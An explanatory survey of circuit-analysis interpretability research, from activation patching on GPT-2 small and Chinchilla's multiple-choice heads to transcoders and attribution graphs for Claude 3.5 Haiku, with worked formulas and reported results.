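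They used forms of activation patching, the technique from the Chicago example, to find out which parts of the model matter. The stored activations come from a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name occurs twice there, so these activations lack the information the task requires. While the model processes the Mary sentence, the researcher overwrites the output of one attention head with the stored one. If the logit difference drops sharply, the head matters for the task. The researcher can also patch in the other direction, restoring one activation from the Mary sentence while the model processes the three-name sentence, to test whether it is enough to bring the right answer back.

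Plain patching measures a head's total effect, including its effect through later heads. Wang and colleagues also wanted to know which heads feed into which, so they developed path patching, which sends the replaced output only along chosen connections, for example from one head straight to the logits. They started at the model's output and worked backwards.

For every token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, as measured by their dot product, the more the head attends to the earlier token. It then copies information from the earlier token's value to the later token.

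In GPT-2 small, "name mover" heads attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and raise the logit of the name they attend to. They pick the right name because "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) alter their queries so that they attend less to "John". The S-inhibition heads get their information from heads that are active at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. These heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself.

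Wang and colleagues found two surprising groups of heads. "Negative name movers" lower the logit of the correct name, and "backup name movers" do little until someone disables the ordinary name movers. When the researchers disabled the ordinary name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

They then tested the circuit in three ways. For faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. For minimality, they checked that each head made a difference, and each accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness is harder to test. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the whole model and $C$ the circuit. If the circuit is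 complete, then removing any set of heads $K$ from both should leave them performing about equally well, so this gap should be small for every $K$:

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

The gap was small when $K$ was chosen at random or a whole class of heads was removed, but a search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was also at least as faithful as the full circuit. A circuit can therefore score high on faithfulness while missing many of the components the model uses.

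Knowing the circuit did help researchers write inputs that the model gets wrong. The circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, so they added a sentence that mentions Mary a second time. The model then assigned a higher probability to the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%.

Even this circuit leaves out the MLP layers. GPT-2 small can still do the task if it loses any one MLP layer after the first, but not if it loses all the later ones together. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLP layers for future work.

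### Why multiple-choice questions?

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tested whether the same techniques would work on Chinchilla, a model about 600 times larger than GPT-2 small. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads (80 layers with 64 each), compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

They chose questions from MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. To answer one, a model has to work out which option is right and then output its letter. Lieberum and colleagues scored three sizes of Chinchilla in two ways, by the letter and by the text of the answer:

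| Chinchilla model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model seems to have some of the knowledge but cannot use it to pick the right letter. A test that requires no knowledge supports this. The researchers asked which of four options was identical to a given fragment of a word, and only the largest model did better than chance. The smaller ones answered with one of the four letters but chose among them at random.

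Only the large model in this family therefore had the skill of producing the right letter. This skill resembles the tasks on which circuit analysis had already worked, since it requires a short procedure more than broad knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues studied only this skill, not how Chinchilla works out which option is right. They suggest that the small models may fail simply because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data.

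### Finding the last steps

They began with direct logit attribution, which calculates how much each component adds to the score of each possible answer. The residual stream is a sum, so the logits are a sum as well, apart from one rescaling step. Leaving out the original token vector, we can write

$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}}\, W_U \sum_{\ell=1}^{80}\Big[m_\ell + \sum_{i=1}^{64} h_\ell^i\Big]$$

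Here $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, $h_\ell^i$ is the output of head $i$ in that layer, and the matrix $W_U$ converts a vector in the residual stream into one score per token. RMS is the root mean square of the final residual stream, by which the model divides. If we treat RMS as fixed, a component with output $f(p)$ on prompt $p$ makes a direct contribution of

$$\Delta_f(p) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}_p}\, W_U f(p)$$

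Adding the same amount to the logits of all four letters doesn't change which one is highest, so Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the average over A, B, C and D. Suppose B is correct and a head adds 2.0 to the logit of B and 0.4 to each of the others. The average is 0.8, so the head's net contribution to the right answer is 1.2. This calculation ignores components that only make the model answer with a letter. It is also much faster than patching, because a single run gives the contributions of all 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers, while patching takes a separate run for each.

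Averaged over 128 questions, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, together less than 1% of the model's components, accounted for 80% of the summed positive contributions.

Later layers can cancel a component's direct contribution, so Lieberum and colleagues patched each of the 45 components separately to measure its total effect. The total effects matched the direct contributions only loosely. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects. On questions whose answer was B, almost every component had a negative total effect, which the researchers could not explain.

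Patching all 45 activations together gave a much clearer result. The researchers ran Chinchilla on one question and inserted the 45 activations from a question with a different answer. The model then mostly gave the second question's answer, recovering most of its normal accuracy.

This is an easier test than the one Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small. They removed the relevant information from all heads outside the circuit, so the circuit's own heads had to compute the answer from the names. In Chinchilla, the 45 activations came from an intact run on the second question, in which the earlier layers had already computed the answer. The result shows that the answer passes through these components on its way to the output, but not that they could produce it without the rest of the model's normal computation.

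### What do the "correct letter" heads compute?

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the heads by which tokens they attend to from the end of the prompt. Some attend to all four letters about equally, some mostly to one fixed letter, and some to the last few tokens. The "correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right answer, whichever it is, and raise its logit.

In a transformer like Chinchilla, a token can only receive information from earlier tokens. The letter C comes before the text of option C, so its activations cannot encode whether that text is correct. The answer is probably already present at the end of the prompt, and the correct letter heads use it to find the matching letter. The researchers traced the answer one step further back, to heads they call "content gatherers". These attend from the end of the prompt to the last word of the correct option and influence the queries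 of the correct letter heads.

They then looked at what the queries and keys contain. They split each into its average over many prompts ($q_\mu$ for queries, $k_\mu$ for keys) and the remainder ($q_\delta$ and $k_\delta$), so that the match between a query and a key becomes

$$(q_\mu + q_\delta) \cdot (k_\mu + k_\delta)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. Only the product of the two remainders, $q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$, distinguished the right letter from the others. The remainders are 128-dimensional vectors, but the researchers could reduce them to three dimensions without making the heads worse at selecting the answer.

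The number three is not very surprising, because keys for the same letter cluster tightly, giving four clusters. Measured from their common average, the four cluster centres add up to zero, so they span at most three dimensions. In Chinchilla they form a tetrahedron. The more important finding is that the other 125 of the 128 dimensions hardly matter for this choice.

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list", so that a query for the second item would match the key of the second label. If so, the heads should work just as well with other labels. Changing the punctuation between the options made little difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, patching in the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the negative log probability of the correct letter). With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla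 did badly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The keys for random letters pointed in roughly the same direction as the originals but were shorter. The heads therefore seem to use both an item's position in the list and the identity of the familiar letters. The researchers wrote the head's operation as a few lines of pseudocode, with variables such as "correct item number", but stressed that these names are only approximately right. Such an explanation could not reliably predict what the head would do with options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

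### Was size to blame?

Lieberum and colleagues found the components near the output of the 70-billion-parameter model, but only partly explained what those components compute. Their circuit leaves out much of the computation between the question and those components, and they don't know how the content gatherers pick out the right option. They also treated each MLP layer as a single block, although it contains many neurons that may do different things.

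Some of these gaps are present in GPT-2 small too. Wang and colleagues didn't analyze the inside of the MLP layers either, and could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they found that some of the heads that directly affect the output already behaved in a more complicated way than name movers. Unlike the Chinchilla circuit, the GPT-2 small circuit reaches back to the input, but Wang and colleagues studied a task that didn't require the model to retrieve knowledge, and the DeepMind team had decided to concentrate on the final steps.

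Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, wrote in a summary of the work that the techniques had basically kept working. He guessed that the meaning of such components is "pretty messy at all scales", and that researchers could study this messiness more productively in small models.

This guess can be checked in smaller models that can answer multiple-choice questions. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied two of them, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes to predict the model's answer from its activations after the last option, and then reassigned the letters while leaving the options in the same order. Right after the last option, the probes could still predict the position of the chosen option but no longer its letter. Close to the answer, they could predict the letter but no longer the position. The models apparently choose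 an option first and look up its letter later, which agrees with the account of Chinchilla. In Qwen3-8B, relabelling the options also changed how the activations encoded list position, so this model mixes position with the identity of the letters much as Chinchilla does, and at least some of the mess does not require 70 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the order of the options mattered more.

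Wong and colleagues point to a different weakness in earlier work, including the Chinchilla study and *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a later study of how models pick the letter. Both studies intervened mainly at the last token, and the letter may already have been determined by then.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) got further in working out what activations mean in a larger model, Llama-3-70B. They used short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, for example, Bob comes first and has beer, Carla comes second and has coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her cup contains. In a second story, Carla comes first and has tea. The researchers took the activation at the final token of the second story and inserted it into the first. After layer 56, this changed the answer from "coffee"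 to "tea", so the activation at that depth contains the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activation at those layers must contain something like "the drink mentioned first", which the model then looks up in whichever story it is reading.

This "ordering ID" is close to the "Nth item" that Lieberum and colleagues had proposed, and here it correctly predicted a surprising answer. Prakash and colleagues also report results for Llama-3.1-405B. Their stories follow a rigid template, and they only used examples that the model answers correctly. They also mostly patched the whole residual stream at a token, so their results explain the information better than they explain the attention heads that move it. Still, a 70-billion-parameter model can evidently contain representations with a clear, testable meaning.

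### Which came first?

In October 2023, three months after the Chinchilla study appeared, Gurnee and Tegmark published probes of Llama-2-70B, as did Zou and colleagues. Marks and Tegmark added the model to their study in 2024. Also in October 2023, Todd and colleagues published their work on function vectors, in which they patched Llama-2-70B head by head. To find the heads that carry a task, they inserted each head's average output into a prompt whose demonstrations had shuffled answers, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. A function vector built from the top 100 heads raised average accuracy on six tasks, without demonstrations, from 8.2% to 83.8%. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the same procedure with 10 heads raised it from 5.5% to 57.5%.

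| Date | Study | Largest model | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Neelakantan and colleagues | GPT with 175B, after further training | Linear probes |
| November 2022 | Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 117M | Circuit from input to output, without MLPs |
| July 2023 | Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla, 70B | Partial circuit near the output |
| October 2023 | Gurnee and Tegmark; Zou and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | Probes for places, dates and truthfulness |
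| October 2023 | Todd and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | Head-by-head patching, then steering |
| May 2025 | Prakash and colleagues | Llama-3.1-405B | Patching to test a proposed algorithm |

If partial circuits count, circuit analysis was applied to a 70-billion-parameter model before the best-known probing papers studied models that large, though well after linear probes were first used at that scale. None of the 2023 studies traced a full circuit from input to output like the one found in GPT-2 small.

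### Do circuits get harder to find as models grow?

Comparing Chinchilla with GPT-2 small cannot show how model size affects circuits, because the tasks differ too. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits for the same tasks across much smaller models, the Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used an automatic method that estimates the importance of every connection in a fixed number of runs, whatever the size of the model. For the indirect-object task, all the models from 160 million parameters upwards used much the same algorithm, with name movers and S-inhibition heads. Larger models tended to have circuits with more components. The correlation between model size and number of components was between 0.6 and 0.9 on the four tasks, although it rests on only a handful of models.

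A circuit with more components takes longer to describe, but it isn't necessarily harder to understand if the extra heads have the same functions. Tigges and colleagues warn that the similarity may not hold for tasks that small models cannot do, since these might allow more varied algorithms.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to 7 billion parameters. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, it reports circuits of 312 components in GPT-2 Large, 423 in Pythia-2.8B and 487 in Llama-7B. The share of the model's behaviour that the circuit preserves falls only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.83 to 0.81, even though the number of parameters grows roughly ninefold. The three models come from different families, so size may not be the only cause of the decline.

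Parameter count may also be the wrong measure of size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for copying a sequence of tokens from five Pythia models. The circuit had about 3,500 connections in the 410-million-parameter model but only about 900 in the 1-billion-parameter model. The larger model has fewer layers and fewer heads per layer, so it has only an eighth as many possible connections.

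Makou and colleagues found another problem with such counts. When they repeated the search on the same model and task, they got different circuits that did the same job. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of these circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. A circuit's size therefore depends partly on which of many workable circuits the search returns.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than size. In ordinary multi-head attention, which the Pythia models use, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped query attention, which the Qwen2.5 models use, several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to do 80% damage to the model's performance on three tasks:

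| Model | Indirect object | Repeated sequence | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The numbers differ greatly between the two families and don't rise steadily with size within either one. Part of the difference between the families comes from the counting method. Disabling a shared set of keys and values affects every head that uses it (six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in Qwen2.5-7B), so one ablation does far more in Qwen than in Pythia.

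It is also doubtful that Venkatesh found circuits for these tasks in the two larger Qwen models. The decisive heads there are in the first layer, and the same shared keys and values matter most for both indirect objects and facts. A component that early may do basic processing that everything afterwards depends on. If so, removing it would ruin both tasks without showing how the model does either. As a control, Venkatesh disabled heads in other layers, which caused little or no damage, but this shows only that the first-layer heads matter more.

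The Pythia figures are unstable too. The last column uses only facts that all three Pythia models recall correctly. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it recalled correctly, the count for Pythia-6.9B fell from 93 to 4, and the counts decreased with model size instead of rising and then falling. The two families also differ in their training data and tokenizers. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with and without grouped queries.

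The study does offer evidence against a simple rule that bigger models have more diffuse circuits, at least up to 7 billion parameters. Few comparisons include models even that large. Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models out of their circuit search to save computation, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent circuits are from one input to the next, uses models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. None of these studies follows a single task from models the size of GPT-2 small to models the size of Chinchilla, so they cannot show whether the DeepMind team would have found a tidier circuit in a smaller model.

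## How did replacement models bring circuit tracing to a production model?

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published circuit diagrams for the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model then in use. In the Chinchilla study, Lieberum and colleagues had treated each MLP layer as a single block. The Anthropic researchers examined the computation inside these layers by building a replacement model, a copy of Haiku in which millions of easier-to-interpret features approximate the work of the MLP layers. Building it required several tools that researchers had developed since 2023, each of which addressed a problem the previous one had left unsolved.

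### Splitting activations into features

Single neurons can be poor units for circuit analysis because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

In October 2023, the month in which the Llama-2-70B probes appeared, Bricken and colleagues published a way around this. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

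$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ measures how active the feature is. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. The matrix $W_e$ and the constants $b$, $b_d$ and $b_e$ control when features switch on and correct for fixed offsets. If $\hat{x}$ is the rewritten vector, training makes this sum as small as possible:

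$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate copies and the second penalizes feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to copy its input using only a few features at a time. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels and no concept chosen in advance. Researchers find out afterwards what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The transformer in this study had one layer with 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and focused on one with 4,096. They had also tried to train language models without superposition, but gave up.

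Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, so training favours it even without superposition.

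In 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, and found features there too, which had not been obvious in advance. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up produced a version of the model, known as Golden Gate Claude, that kept bringing up the bridge. This was steering with a direction from the autoencoder's dictionary instead of from labelled examples. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes the circuit papers of 2025 as a follow-up to this research.

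Researchers can use a dictionary of features to identify what a model represents at some point in its computation. To trace a circuit, they also need to know how one feature affects the next.

### Getting through the MLP layers

Sparse autoencoders are bad at answering that question, because an MLP layer sits between the features before it and the features after it. A feature typically involves very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. Let $z$ be the activation of a feature before the layer, $y$ the layer's output, and $z'$ the activation of a feature after it. A standard estimate of the first feature's effect on the second is

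$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor depends on the rest of the input. A researcher might find that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one text, and still not know whether it would do so in another text or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, solved this with a small change to the autoencoder. A transcoder has nearly the same structure:

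$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. Training minimizes $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2$ plus a penalty on feature activity. The transcoder can therefore replace the MLP layer, using its features to approximate the layer's output.

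Each feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector $d$, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct effect of feature $i$ on feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the text, but the product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the same for every text, so researchers can calculate it from the weights alone. They can also calculate which tokens directly activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects Polish and similar surnames.

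Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoder features were harder to understand than autoencoder features. They mixed 50 random features of each kind from a 410-million-parameter model and judged them without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. The largest model they studied had 1.4 billion parameters.

### Features that write to many layers

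Using one transcoder per layer leads to long chains of features in a deep model, because many layers in a row can strengthen the same concept. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where such transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. If the transcoder at any of these layers misses the feature, the chain breaks and the researcher can't trace it further back.

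Their solution is the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the estimate of the MLP output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. All layers train together to minimize the total squared error $\sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2$ plus a penalty on feature activity.

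In the Copenhagen example, the cross-layer transcoder replaces the whole chain with features in layer 1. For an analogy about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders that had the same total number of features.

The graph with separate transcoders also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two concepts reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph cannot show this interaction. If the original model also works this way, the shorter cross-layer explanation is partly wrong.

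Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.

### A replacement model for one prompt

Once a cross-layer transcoder is trained, researchers can build a full replacement model by removing the MLP layers and using the transcoder's estimates instead. But each estimate is slightly wrong, and the errors build up from layer to layer. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made this test harder by leaving out prompts on which the original was wrong or was more than 80% confident.

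To explain what the original model does on a particular prompt, they build a *local* replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record two things. One is the attention patterns, meaning the weights with which each head mixes information from earlier tokens. The other is the transcoder's error at each layer and token:

$$\varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$$

The local replacement model keeps the attention patterns at the values recorded on a given prompt and adds the errors back in as constants. It also freezes the numbers the model divides by when it rescales the residual stream. With these corrections, its activations and output exactly match the original model's on that prompt.

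The two models match by construction, so the match is not evidence that they work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

### Why freezing makes the effects linear

A transformer's output is not a simple sum of contributions from its input, because MLP neurons respond nonlinearly, attention patterns change with the residual stream, and the rescaling steps divide the residual stream by a measure of its size.

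Attention is easiest to see in a formula. A head adds the following to the residual stream at token $t$:

$$\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information the head copies, and $\alpha_{ts}$ is the weight it gives to token $s$. Normally, $\alpha_{ts}$ depends on $x_s$ and $x_t$ through the queries and keys, so doubling $x_s$ does not simply double the result. If $\alpha_{ts}$ is fixed, doubling $x_s$ doubles the result. Dividing by a fixed number is likewise multiplication by a constant. The transcoder replaces the MLP neurons with features that add their decoder vectors directly to the residual stream.

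Only additions and multiplications by constants now lie between the decoder of one feature and the encoder of the next. A single number can therefore express the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_\ell\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it adds at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder. The matrix $J_\ell$ adds up all the routes from there to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The target's value before its threshold is then simply the sum of what it receives:

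$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

The sum includes earlier features, the original tokens and the errors. As an invented example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. If its activation were 8, it would contribute 4. The thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left, and they apply when an effect passes through an intermediate feature.

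This also makes the calculation fast, because one backward pass through the frozen model gives all the direct effects on a chosen feature.

### From millions of connections to a diagram

The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, tokens, errors and possible outputs, and whose edges are the direct effects between them. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, but the graph for a short prompt can still have millions of edges.

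Ameisen and colleagues prune it by measuring how much each node influences the output along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale so that the edges into each node add up to one. If $M$ is the matrix of these values, $M^2$ covers paths of two steps, $M^3$ paths of three steps, and so on. The total influence is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

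A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers read and group them by hand. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers group them. They tried to automate the grouping and found no method that worked for all their cases.

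The graph describes the replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, researchers change a group of features in the original, usually by setting their activations to the negative of their normal values. They then check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". A person would need two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A language model might not need to go through Texas if it had memorized the answer from similar sentences.

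The attribution graph contains the middle step, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues call "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin", which raises the probability of the answer. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes together.

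If the model identifies the state and the need to name a capital in separate branches, suppressing one branch should not affect the other. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "capital" features, "say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened and Texas hardly changed. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

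In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped the state. They first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph that leads through California to Sacramento. When they then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". They made similar swaps with places that are not US states, but some of these swaps worked only when they activated the new features more strongly.

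Adding California features is much like adding a steering vector, and a researcher could have found a California direction from labelled examples. With the graph, the researcher can also predict where in the computation the change should take effect and which other features should stay the same.

### How much of the model does a graph explain?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

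One reason is that the transcoders are approximate. The 50% match between replacement and original is for the small research model, and the approximation is rougher for Haiku. Haiku's largest transcoder had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's, even though Haiku's had three times as many features and used more of them per token (235 compared with 88).

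The errors appear in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret or trace to a cause, and they can dominate the graph on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried a request in jumbled capital letters for malicious software, which Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were errors, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

The intervention tests also have weaknesses. For each group, Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which favours the graph. They also ran a more systematic check, making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but further on the two models diverged considerably. A graph is therefore more reliable for nearby steps than distant ones.

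Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no "say during" feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features got narrower as the transcoder got larger. A larger transcoder reduces the errors but gives researchers more features to combine.

By default, a graph shows only active features, although an inactive one can matter just as much. Haiku's features for well-known people suppress other features that promote answers like "I can't answer that". To explain why the model confidently answers a question about someone, a researcher has to notice that the suppressed features are missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

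### One prompt at a time

Each attribution graph explains one output for one prompt, so it is narrower in scope than the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which covers a family of sentences.

In principle, transcoders allow conclusions that hold across texts, because part of the connection between two features is the same for every text. But millions of features share one residual stream, and many pairs have large weights between them even though they are never active together. These weights have no effect on the model's behavior, and they make it harder to find the weights that do.

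Ameisen and colleagues made the most progress on addition, where they could test every case. For "36+59=", Haiku uses parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, another computes its last digit, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in "36", the model confidently answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 in "59" should give 92, but the model answered 91.

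They then ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least 10 of them. Within this narrow set, most connections made sense and followed a more general version of the same pattern. For most other behaviour, they found the general connections hard to understand.

### The missing half: attention

Freezing the attention patterns makes the effects linear, but the graph then can't explain those patterns. It can show that a head copied information from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the token it copied from.

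For some prompts, this leaves out the only interesting part. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because certain attention heads attend to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. Researchers had worked out this mechanism in tiny models years before. The attribution graph for Haiku shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared before, which Ameisen and colleagues concede is arguably a step backwards.

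The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions, which the Chinchilla study examined. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of a feature active on the tokens that follow that letter. The graph doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. The researchers found three features by hand that are active on correct answers and showed by intervention that these matter, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. The DeepMind team had made more progress on this step by studying the queries and keys of individual attention heads.

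Later in 2025, a follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, added attention to the graphs. If we write the residual stream at both tokens as a sum of features, the match between a head's query and key becomes a sum over pairs:

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\, \big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\big)$$

Here feature $i$ is active at the token that attends and feature $j$ at the token that receives attention. The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. A large term means this pair of features draws the head's attention. The similar calculation in the Chinchilla study had only four terms. With a hundred active features at each token, every head has about 10,000 terms for each pair of tokens, so this part of the explanation is much harder to keep small. The Anthropic researchers report that this addition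 to the method let them confirm some earlier guesses about Haiku.

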